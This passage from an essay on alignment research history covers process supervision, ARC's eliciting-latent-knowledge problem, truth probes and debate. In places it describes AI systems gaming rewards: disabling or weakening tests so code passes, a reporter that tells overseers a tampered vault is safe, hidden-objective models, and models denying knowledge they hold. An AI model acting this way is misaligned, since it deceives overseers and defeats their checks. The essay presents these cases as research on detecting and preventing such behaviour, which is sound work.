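Uesato and colleagues hired annotators to label data for the process reward model. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by the model, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before it was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". After discarding unreliable annotations, Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 labelled steps. These were too few to train a good model from scratch, so they fine-tuned the outcome reward model instead.

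A problem from GSM8K shows how the labels differ. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. How many does each person get? The correct working goes from 8 dozen to 96 cookies to 6 each. The table adds two invented solutions and ticks the steps each method would treat as correct.

| Solution | Outcome labels | Li's matching rule | Human step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
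| 8 dozen; 96 cookies; 6 each | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 8 dozen; 80 cookies; 5 each | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| 8 dozen; "there are 96 people in a dozen"; 6 each | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✗ |

The matching rule catches the arithmetic slip as well as a person does, but it misses the nonsense about 96 people because it checks for faults only in solutions with wrong answers. Models do sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One of DeepMind's models, asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, explained that "there are 2 days in a day" and then gave the right number.

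Uesato and colleagues therefore measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems a system gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one bad step.

| How the system learned, and how it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
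| Imitation of written solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation; outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation; process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation; Li's step-level verifier | 15.9% | Not reported |

The best-known result is that the first two rows have similar final-answer error but very different reasoning error. These rows compare a model that learned only from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt, with one that learned from thousands of solutions written by people. Neither row involves a reward model. The figures for reasoning error are noisy because they rest on 200 problems per system and the raters often disagreed. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

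There was hardly any difference between the two reward models. Uesato and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared the outcome reward model's predictions with the human labels. The model had not been trained on step labels, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Apparently, learning to recognize a bad step was easier for the model than learning to work out the answer itself and check. The team warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

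In late 2022, a company that cared only about correct final answers had little reason to pay for human step labels. DeepMind's best system for final answers was trained against the outcome reward model and had an error rate of 12.7%, while the version trained against the process reward model had an error rate of 12.9%.

When tested, Li's method had an error rate of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the process reward model, a difference of about 24 problems out of 1,319. It also did slightly worse than the ordinary outcome reward model. Capabilities research had used step labels first, but its version did without human labelling and didn't obviously work. Someone still had to decide that it was worth having people label steps, and DeepMind's team had a safety reason to do so. They said they cared about reasoning errors because these go undetected when people check only the answers.

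### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made the decisive case for process reward models. They describe their method as similar to that of Uesato's team and say the main differences are a stronger model (GPT-4, before its training on human feedback), a harder set of problems called MATH, and far more labels. People rated about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

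The reward model's score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct, which Lightman and colleagues calculated by multiplying the scores for the steps:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of the ten drops to 30%, the score falls to 25%, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer, so that money wasn't wasted on obvious errors. In a smaller simulated experiment, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The final reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On a couple of hundred questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, against 63.8%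 for the outcome reward model.

That comparison was unfair in some ways, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner one, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers to supervise smaller models. When the smaller models learned from identical solutions, step labels led to better performance than outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind found no difference because it had so few step labels, and their own results suggest that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

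The paper gives two reasons for OpenAI's choice. Step labels show exactly where an error is, which makes learning easier. They also reward reasoning that people endorse, a point for which the paper cites Ought's post. OpenAI's public summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method was also the better one, at least in mathematics. OpenAI hoped that this would make other developers more willing to adopt it.

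The list of people involved gives evidence for both answers. Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, is an author. Uesato and his DeepMind colleague Francis Song appear in the acknowledgements for feedback and discussions, so the two laboratories were in direct contact. But Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who led the 2021 work on verifiers, are among the four primary authors, and Cobbe is the corresponding author. They had known for a year and a half that final-answer labels reward lucky guesses. Lightman's team may well have begun before DeepMind published. They don't give a start date, but the six months between the two papers is a short time to collect over a million labels (before filtering) in ten successive rounds.

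Without Ought or Uesato, Cobbe and Kosaraju would probably have tried human step labels anyway, though it might have taken them another year. They had the problem, the money and a paper by Li's team that showed a crude version. DeepMind's results would have discouraged a team interested only in accuracy, which supports the view that the alignment argument was essential. But without the oversight programme, those results wouldn't have existed either.

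### Who cited whom

The reference lists of the four publications show how quickly the older arguments dropped out of sight.

| | Cobbe's verifiers (2021) | Li's step labels (2022) | Ought's post (2022) | Decoupled approval (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | – | No | No |
| Uesato and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lightman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's public summary | No | No | No | No |

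None of the four cites Christiano's posts on approval-directed agents, although Ought named him as a main source of its ideas. The public summary has three references, and only one, Uesato's 2022 paper, concerns process supervision. A reader who began there would conclude that the subject started with DeepMind in November 2022, and would miss both the informal writing on oversight from 2014 onwards and the capabilities paper that used step labels five months earlier.

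Lightman and colleagues cite Cobbe's group for the way they trained their outcome reward model, Li's and Uesato's groups for a voting rule, and Ought for the claim that process supervision is inherently safer. Their methods came from verifier research, with DeepMind's comparison as the template, and the long tradition of oversight research provided a reason to care about the result.

### Labels without people

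Human labels were expensive, and researchers soon looked for ways to do without them. Math-Shepherd, from late 2023, and OmegaPRM, which Google researchers published in 2024, both let the model label its own steps. To judge a step, the model continues from that point several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer:

$$\text{label} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations}}$$

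If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. OmegaPRM reduced the computation needed by using binary search to find the first error, halving the range of steps each time.

This is much closer to Li's method than to DeepMind's. The label is an estimate of the chance of eventual success, which is what an outcome reward model learns to estimate at each step, according to Uesato and colleagues. The methods that spread through capabilities research scored every step, as process supervision does, but all their information came from outcomes. Researchers who started from verifiers could have developed these methods without Ought, Christiano or either laboratory's human labels, although Lightman's results must have encouraged them.

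Process reward models then became less prominent as a way to train the strongest reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right, and they reported that a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model. They still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman's team had tested.

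A theoretical result from the same year suggests why outcomes might be enough. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved that learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows, provided the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. That polynomial increase can still be large in practice, but the theorem rules out the exponential gap that many people would have guessed from the difficulty of working out which of a hundred steps caused a failure.

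Ought had anticipated this, noting in its post that structured systems for vision and language had repeatedly lost to systems trained end to end, and that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that impressive results from process-based feedback would change researchers' tastes. Lightman's results were impressive, but with R1 at least one leading developer went back to outcomes when these worked better. So the oversight programme deserves little credit or blame for the capabilities of models like R1 on account of process supervision.

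### The incentive to tamper

Capabilities researchers have good reasons to want step labels, but all of them concern reaching the right outcome, whereas the alignment work on process supervision aimed to stop the outcome from shaping behaviour at all.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that talks repeatedly to the same users. If its developers train it to maximize total reported satisfaction, it may learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. With process-based feedback, users would instead evaluate each action. An action could still happen to change what users want later, but that change wouldn't raise the action's reward, so training wouldn't teach the assistant to cause it.

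Automatic step labels don't offer this protection. Suppose an AI system is writing software and one of its steps disables a difficult test. Every continuation from that step now passes, so the step gets a perfect score. A person who read the step before it took effect would probably reject it. Human and automatic labeling both attach a number to each step, so calling the training data "step-level" doesn't show whether the system is rewarded for steps a person would approve or for steps that lead to a passing result.

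DeepMind researchers developed the protective version further in 2025 as MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is myopic in that it never passes reward back from later events to earlier actions, but the overseer considers where an action is likely to lead when rating it. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write weak tests that its code would pass. With MONA, the quality of the tests depended on the overseer's opinion of them, and writing weak ones brought no benefit.

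Under MONA, a system can reason between actions in ways no person understands, so long as it acts only through proposals that somebody can assess. The mathematical work, by contrast, studied only readable reasoning, so even perfecting Li's step labels would not necessarily have led to MONA.

Would capabilities research have produced something like process supervision? An obvious deterrent is that the overseer has to recognize a good action without waiting to see whether it works. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Developers can train a system on power consumption and chip area without knowing how to design chips, but they would need detailed expert knowledge to approve individual moves. That requirement makes process supervision unattractive to anyone whose main aim is performance.

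On the other hand, gaming of tests is now a commercial problem as well as a theoretical one, since customers don't want software whose tests pass because the model weakened them. That gives capabilities teams a motive to prevent it that they lacked in 2014. But their natural first response is to write better tests and penalize the tricks they catch. Uesato and colleagues objected that this works only for tampering that people can detect. A company could make such fixes for years before deciding to stop rewarding outcomes, and it might never do so if the undetected cases cost it nothing.

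The oversight programme therefore had almost no lead on step labels for mathematics, and was arguably behind, since Li's team published first. It may have gained some months or a year on human step labels. In 2014 Christiano had the central idea for removing the incentive to tamper, and DeepMind had a working algorithm in 2020, when language models that could write out their reasoning barely existed. A capabilities team would have had little reason to look for such a method until its own models started cheating on tests.

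## Eliciting latent knowledge: an oversight problem or a branch of interpretability?

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on how to get a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. By then, interpretability researchers had spent at least five years reading information out of neural networks, and most of the tools now used to look for truth inside language models came from them. We therefore need to assign credit separately for the technique of training a probe to tell whether a model represents a statement as true and for the problem of getting honest reports on matters people can't check.

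### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The system relies on a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. It searches through sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

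Some sequences lead to a good video because the diamond is safe, and others because somebody has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond. The owner can't tell these apart, so a search for good-looking videos may well find the second kind. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to forecast what a tampered camera would show, and the problem is to get that information out.

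An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People train it on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

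| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the vault | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, because nobody can label the third correctly. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes. In the chemical plant from the first section, a human simulator would list the risks that the engineer would have found herself.

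ARC later ran a prize contest for solutions. The honourable mentions in its *ELK prize results* include a proposal that starts from two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter can give different answers in the two worlds without being honest in either.

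### Why debate and amplification were not enough

ARC's researchers worked by playing a game in which one person proposes a training strategy and another looks for any plausible case, however unlikely, where it would fail. ARC's report considers three ways of getting better labels and rejects each one.

1. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person could exploit, and the operator picks number 9 while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observers will now get the answer wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. It would still miss an attack that no human could think of.
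2. AI assistants trained by debate or amplification help the operator to understand more. The report assumes that they work perfectly. Even so, training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. A system that predicts how a protein folds could be much cheaper than one that can teach a biologist why. The predictor's knowledge could then run ahead of anything the assistants can explain.
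3. People adopt whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions, which a search has found for them. The best picture may contain nothing they would recognize as a diamond.

The second case is the clearest evidence about where the problem came from. Debate and amplification are ways to improve a human judge, and ARC argued that an improved judge can still fall short of the model. Christiano and colleagues wrote that even if every other objection to those methods could be met, "we believe they still don't address ELK", their abbreviation for eliciting latent knowledge. They added that ARC was working on ELK because Christiano had spent time on the obstacles to debate and amplification and had come to think that the worst ones arise even when the methods succeed. They also thanked Jonathan Uesato, who was then comparing process and outcome supervision at DeepMind, for discussions.

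The Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't claim to have discovered the problem. It said that readers who think the problem is important should give "significant epistemic credit" to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, who had been interested in it long before. MIRI's version, called ontology identification, is the problem of matching the concepts in an AI system's model of the world with the concepts people use to state their goals. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC claimed only to have offered many possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty. Since ARC had good reason to claim more, this is good evidence that the core of the problem was older.

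### Catching a reporter in an inconsistency

After ruling out better labels, ARC considered penalties on complexity and computing time that might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. A complexity penalty might help because translating a few concepts could take fewer parameters than simulating a whole person. The report gives a counterexample to each penalty, usually one where the predictor is so large that honest translation needs more parameters or computing time than simulating a person.

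Penalizing inconsistency was more promising. Suppose the predictor has learned that repeatedly accessing one spot in the computer's memory can corrupt the camera. When it detects this pattern, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief. The two are independent, so both happen about 0.5% of the time, and the diamond looks safe in about half of these cases.

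A person can see the memory pattern but doesn't understand what it does. A human simulator, which answers as that person would, has to account for how often the diamond looks safe. In its answers, tampering occurs in 25% of cases, a successful defence in 25%, and both in only 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. Each answer looks fine alone, but the low overlap could reveal that the answers come from a simulator.

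ARC also replied to this, arguing that a dishonest reporter could work out which correlations will look odd and adjust its answers to remove them, perhaps with little extra computation. But the general idea, that true answers must be consistent with each other in ways false ones needn't be, reappeared a year later in an experiment on language models.

Christiano and colleagues also discussed interpretability, which they called "extremely closely related" to their own approach. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, people could look at the neuron and wouldn't need a reporter. They thought the hard cases were those where a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals, because a person looking for the concept can then end up constructing it. They thought the difference in method was more important. ARC wanted a procedure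 that works however the predictor works, while interpretability researchers study how present models store knowledge and try to keep up as models improve.

### What interpretability already had

In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks, without changing the networks. They called these classifiers probes, and found that the categories became easier to separate with each successive layer. Language researchers soon used probes to look for grammar.

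In the same year, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They took pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracted one embedding from the other, and found that the main direction of the differences tracked gender. The method needs only pairs of items that differ in the property of interest.

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned to factual knowledge with LAMA, a test in which a language model fills in blanks such as "Dante was born in ___". Models did surprisingly well without being trained for the task. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the probability that their own answers were right, and found that large models could often give a reasonable estimate. The Anthropic paper is weaker evidence of what researchers outside scalable oversight would have done, because Amodei,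 who runs the company, had co-written the early oversight proposals.

By 2022, researchers had probes, tests of factual knowledge, and evidence that models represent something about their own reliability. Building a probe for truth required only a small further step. But all this work relied on questions whose answers somebody already knew. LAMA took its facts from existing databases, and Kadavath's team scored models against benchmarks.

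That is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what a model knows and people don't. A probe trained on human labels can learn to detect either what is true or what people believe, and the two are almost the same on the training questions. They differ on the questions that matter most, where ARC's human simulator would also go wrong. An interpretability researcher in 2021 had little reason to worry about this, because there were still plenty of questions with known answers to study.

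### A probe that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. One of their sample questions is "Is 22+59=237?", and the method handles it in four steps:

1. Write the question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". This is a contrast pair.
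2. Run both versions through a language model and record its internal activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

Call the two probabilities p⁺ (for "Yes") and p⁻ (for "No"). Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

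$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term measures inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Some invented outputs for the sample question show how the terms work together.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
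|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row gives the right answer, since 22+59 is 81, but the second has exactly the same loss, so the loss on one question doesn't show whether the probe is right. The method works only if few simple directions in the model's activations give confident and consistent answers to hundreds of questions, and if the direction training finds is related to truth.

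Even then, the probe does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and his co-authors used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to settle this, in principle, without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions and compared its probe with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model each question without worked examples. The probe got 71.2% right on average, against 67.2% for prompting. These averages leave out T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten sets.

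Well over half of that four-point average gain comes from one model, T5, which rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. Without T5, the average gain is just under two points. RoBERTa did about two points worse with the unsupervised probe than with prompting. An ordinary probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised method closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and that ceiling.

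A second experiment came closer to ARC's problem. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models more likely to answer wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The extra text may have confused the model without misleading it, since a footnote reports that correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The result therefore may not show that the model's output contradicted its latent knowledge. The paper also states that the method had not been tested on models that actively lie.

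They also tried dropping the loss and taking the main direction in which the members of each pair differed. This got 70.1%, only 1.1 points less than the full method. They cite a 2016 paper in which Bolukbasi's team did something very similar with "he" and "she". On these tests, the consistency idea added little to a method that researchers outside the oversight field had used six years earlier.

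### What Burns took from ARC

Burns's paper was not an independent rediscovery, even though he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, outside the laboratories that employed most oversight researchers. He cites ARC's report and describes its problem as similar to his own. He thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for discussions about the work's longer-term impact, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for experiment suggestions and resources early in the project. He also held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra worked when she co-wrote ARC's report.

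Burns mostly borrowed the problem and the reason to care about it. He expected human feedback to stop being useful once models could make claims that people can't assess, and he wanted to learn something about those future models from experiments on today's. Methods without human labels appealed to him because a method that never uses human judgement might work just as well on questions that are too hard for humans.

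Burns's reasons for expecting it to work came from other research, which had found that models learn features they aren't explicitly trained to learn. For example, image models learn to detect edges, word embeddings contain meaningful directions, and language models track the sentiment of a text. Burns thought that truth might be another such feature, because a model predicts text better if it assigns a higher probability to a true sentence after several true ones. He thought alignment researchers underrated this kind of structure, and that too many of them were working on debate and amplification.

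The consistency idea has at least two possible sources. ARC's report had proposed consistency checks, though these were checks across different situations, designed to expose a human simulator. Capabilities researchers were also using logical consistency to improve models' written answers by 2022, and Burns and colleagues cite two papers from that year that did so, including one by Jaehun Jung and colleagues. Burns and colleagues' new step was to apply consistency to a model's activations.

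Christiano liked Burns's paper but disagreed about what mattered in it. He argued that if a model represents truth in a very simple way, an ordinary probe trained on labels will find it too, provided the probe is biased toward simple solutions. If the representation is complicated, he argued, training without labels won't help much. He was also unsurprised that a probe could match prompting, since a model's activations should contain something close to the answer it is about to give. But he thought it more likely than not that truth would remain simple to read from a model's activations for some time past human level, and Burns gave his own version of that hypothesis a 75–80% chance.

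Burns accepted that a probe might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model represents as true. He hoped a model would contain only a few such candidates and that further constraints could separate them. For example, on a question no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%. Nobody had yet tried this on a model with more knowledge than its testers.

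The paper also interested people outside the field. Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor who had just published on how far language models mirror the motives of human communicators, wished he could have cited it, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A new AI lie detector can reveal its “inner thoughts”*. Leike, then in charge of alignment at OpenAI, offered Burns a job in response. Burns declined at first but later accepted, so his subsequent work belongs to the oversight lineage through his employment as well as his interests.

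### Truth probes with labels

Most of the probes that followed were again trained on labeled data. In April 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations as it read sentences that people had marked true or false. It classified 71% to 83% of new sentences correctly, depending on the model. They were worried that chatbots state falsehoods confidently, which is already a commercial problem and can concern people who never think about superhuman systems.

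Two months later, Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, a method that uses probes to find the parts of a model that best separate true answers from false ones, then shifts the activations there as the model generates its answer. The method raised one model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Li's team compared their direction with one found by Burns's method, so they had read his paper.

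In October 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large enough models separate true from false factual statements along a straight line, and that moving activations along that line changes how the model treats a statement. They cite ARC's report for the general aim of determining whether a model believes what it says.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, adopted ARC's problem by name, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe could usually recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. It lost some accuracy on questions harder than those it had been trained on, but it still worked. The best method used Burns's contrast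 pairs with ordinary labels instead of his loss function.

That paper cites Alain and Bengio for the probe, Burns for the pairs, ARC for the problem, and also Bowman's 2022 paper on scalable oversight. As with process supervision, the methods came from one literature and the motivation from another. Here, though, several of the experimental papers still cite the older argument. The paper's acknowledgements also list Open Philanthropy among the funders, so the work doesn't show that anyone outside the programme would have taken up the question.

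### Prominent features

In 2023, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes of Burns and of Azaria and Mitchell and found that the probes generalized badly. A probe trained on plain statements could fail on statements with the word "not" added.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind had a deeper objection, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that Burns's loss can't pick out truth, because every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Take the property of mentioning an animal. If a question mentions one, let the probe give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and if it doesn't, let the probe give p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. In both cases the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is zero, so

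$$L = 0^2 + 0^2 = 0$$

on every question, and the probe has learned nothing about which answers are true.

In practice a linear probe can't represent every property, so it matters which ones are easiest to find. Farquhar's team added an irrelevant word, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of each prompt, and the unsupervised probes often learned to detect it. In another experiment, a character called Alice gave her opinion of the text in the prompt, and the probes often predicted her opinion. The team concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

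A defender could reply that Burns never claimed to separate a model's knowledge from every other feature that behaves like truth, and that real prompts seldom end in "banana". The case of Alice is harder to dismiss, because a probe that reports a character's opinion fails in the same way as ARC's human simulator, and text written by people is full of characters with opinions. Simple labels would have ruled out the banana feature, but they wouldn't help when the labellers share the character's opinion.

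The criticism came from the same line of research as the method, since DeepMind's *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* cites ARC's report, Burns's paper and his explanation of how it fits into alignment. People already misremember this history. A talk about the DeepMind paper, with the same title, attributes Burns's work to OpenAI, which hired him only after he had done it.

### Elicitation since 2025

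In June 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, among them Burns and Leike, published an unsupervised method at Anthropic that no longer looks at activations. It searches for a set of labels D that the model itself finds coherent, by maximizing

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

Here P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, I(D) counts logical contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between them. The model then trains on its own labels. This worked about as well as training on correct labels in three tasks: checking school mathematics, judging truthfulness and comparing chatbot replies.

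The team gave the standard oversight reason for the work: people can't provide good labels for tasks where models outperform them. They also ran into a version of Farquhar's objection. The method failed to teach a model an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing made that idea prominent in the model. The method can bring out concepts a model already uses, but it doesn't let people specify which concept they want.

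Researchers have also hidden a known fact in a model and tested who could find it. In March 2025 Marks, by then at Anthropic, and many colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The team that failed could only talk to the model. Marks and his colleagues presented this as a test of alignment audits, a broader aim than ARC's, and many of the tools used came from interpretability.

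Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues brought the two lineages closer. Their first paper, in May 2025, has "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title and uses interpretability tools to recover a secret word that a model hints at but never writes. In their second paper that year, models used a secret fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In most tests, the best way to extract the secret was to write the opening words of a confession and let the model continue, which requires no access to its activations.

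Marks was involved in much of this work. He co-wrote one of the early papers on truth probes and gave feedback on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. He then led the hidden-objective study and helped write the paper on coherent labels and the second one on secrets. The newer papers are therefore better evidence that a connected group of researchers kept working on ARC's problem than that several groups arrived at it separately.

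### Credit for the technique and for the problem

Interpretability would have produced truth probes without the oversight programme. The necessary components existed by 2019, and ChatGPT created demand for the probes at the end of 2022. Azaria and Mitchell published within five months of Burns, but they had their own reasons for the work and their method drew little on his. Burns may have brought labelled truth probes forward by a few months, but probably not by a full year.

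Collin Burns's unsupervised method is harder to judge. Without scalable oversight research, it might not have appeared for years, because researchers who had labels would have had no reason to give them up. But it beat prompting by only four percentage points on average, and later tests showed that it could detect an irrelevant word inserted in the prompts, such as "banana", instead of what the model knew. The contrast pairs have been more useful, but somebody adapting the 2016 work on word embeddings could have arrived at them.

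The oversight programme has a much better claim to the problem, though it shares that claim with MIRI. If ARC alone had been missing, a version of the problem would still have existed, but in terms that few machine learning researchers used. ARC restated it as a question about training a network by ordinary means, gave an easy-to-follow example, and explained why better human judges don't solve it. That explanation depended on years of work on debate and amplification, because somebody first had to take seriously the hope that better judges would be enough.

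Without any effort to prepare for superhuman AI, interpretability researchers would still have asked whether models believe what they say. But they would have studied questions with known answers and treated wrong answers as hallucinations. ARC worries instead about a model that has the right information but is rewarded in training for saying what people expect. Companies would eventually have met this problem once customers began to rely on answers they couldn't check, which suggests a delay of perhaps three to five years. That figure is a guess, but the delay would certainly have been longer than for the probes.

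Interpretability researchers already tested whether a probe could find a fact inside a model. The practical result of ARC's problem so far has been to give them a reason to test whether the probe still finds the fact when the model says something else, or when the questions are harder than any the probe was trained on. Somebody has to know the right answers to score these experiments, and ARC's hard case, in which nobody knows them, remains open.

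## Debate: borrowed from complexity theory and reinvented elsewhere

Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand" iterated amplification. Much of what they found was already in the computer science literature. Complexity theorists had studied arguments between two powerful opponents before a weak judge since at least 1981, and in 2017 two blockchain engineers designed a market around such arguments. Irving and colleagues wanted to train the opponents, which both earlier groups had taken as given.

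### What a weak judge can learn from two opponents

Complexity theorists usually call a task feasible if it can be done in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n². Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H and asked which questions it could decide with different kinds of help. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

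| What the judge hears | What best play settles | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) | P | Learning from people's own answers |
| One claim x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| A claim x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A two-round game |
| Many claims and replies in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

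With one claim and one reply, Alice wins if she can make a claim that Bob cannot refute. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player wins a game of Go under perfect play when the number of turns is limited.

A judge who follows a short exchange can settle a calculation that would outlast the universe. Suppose a program runs for 2ᵐ steps but uses little memory, and Alice says its answer is yes. The program's memory is small, so the judge can read a snapshot of it.

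1. Alice states the final snapshot, which shows the answer "yes". Everyone knows the starting one.
2. She states the snapshot halfway through.
3. Bob chooses the half that he says contains an error, and Alice states the snapshot halfway through that half.
4. After m rounds of this, one step is left. The judge checks whether the program really goes from one snapshot to the next.

If Alice's answer is right, she can give a true snapshot in every round, and Bob has no false half to pick. If it's wrong, no midpoint she invents can make both halves correct, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. Bob picks a false half each time, until the judge is left with a false step to check. The number of rounds stays polynomial because each round halves the computation, and a program with so little memory has at most exponentially many different snapshots before it repeats one and loops.

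So a polynomial-time judge who hears two perfect debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE. Debates of this kind can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win by exploring the possible exchanges one at a time, remembering only the current one.

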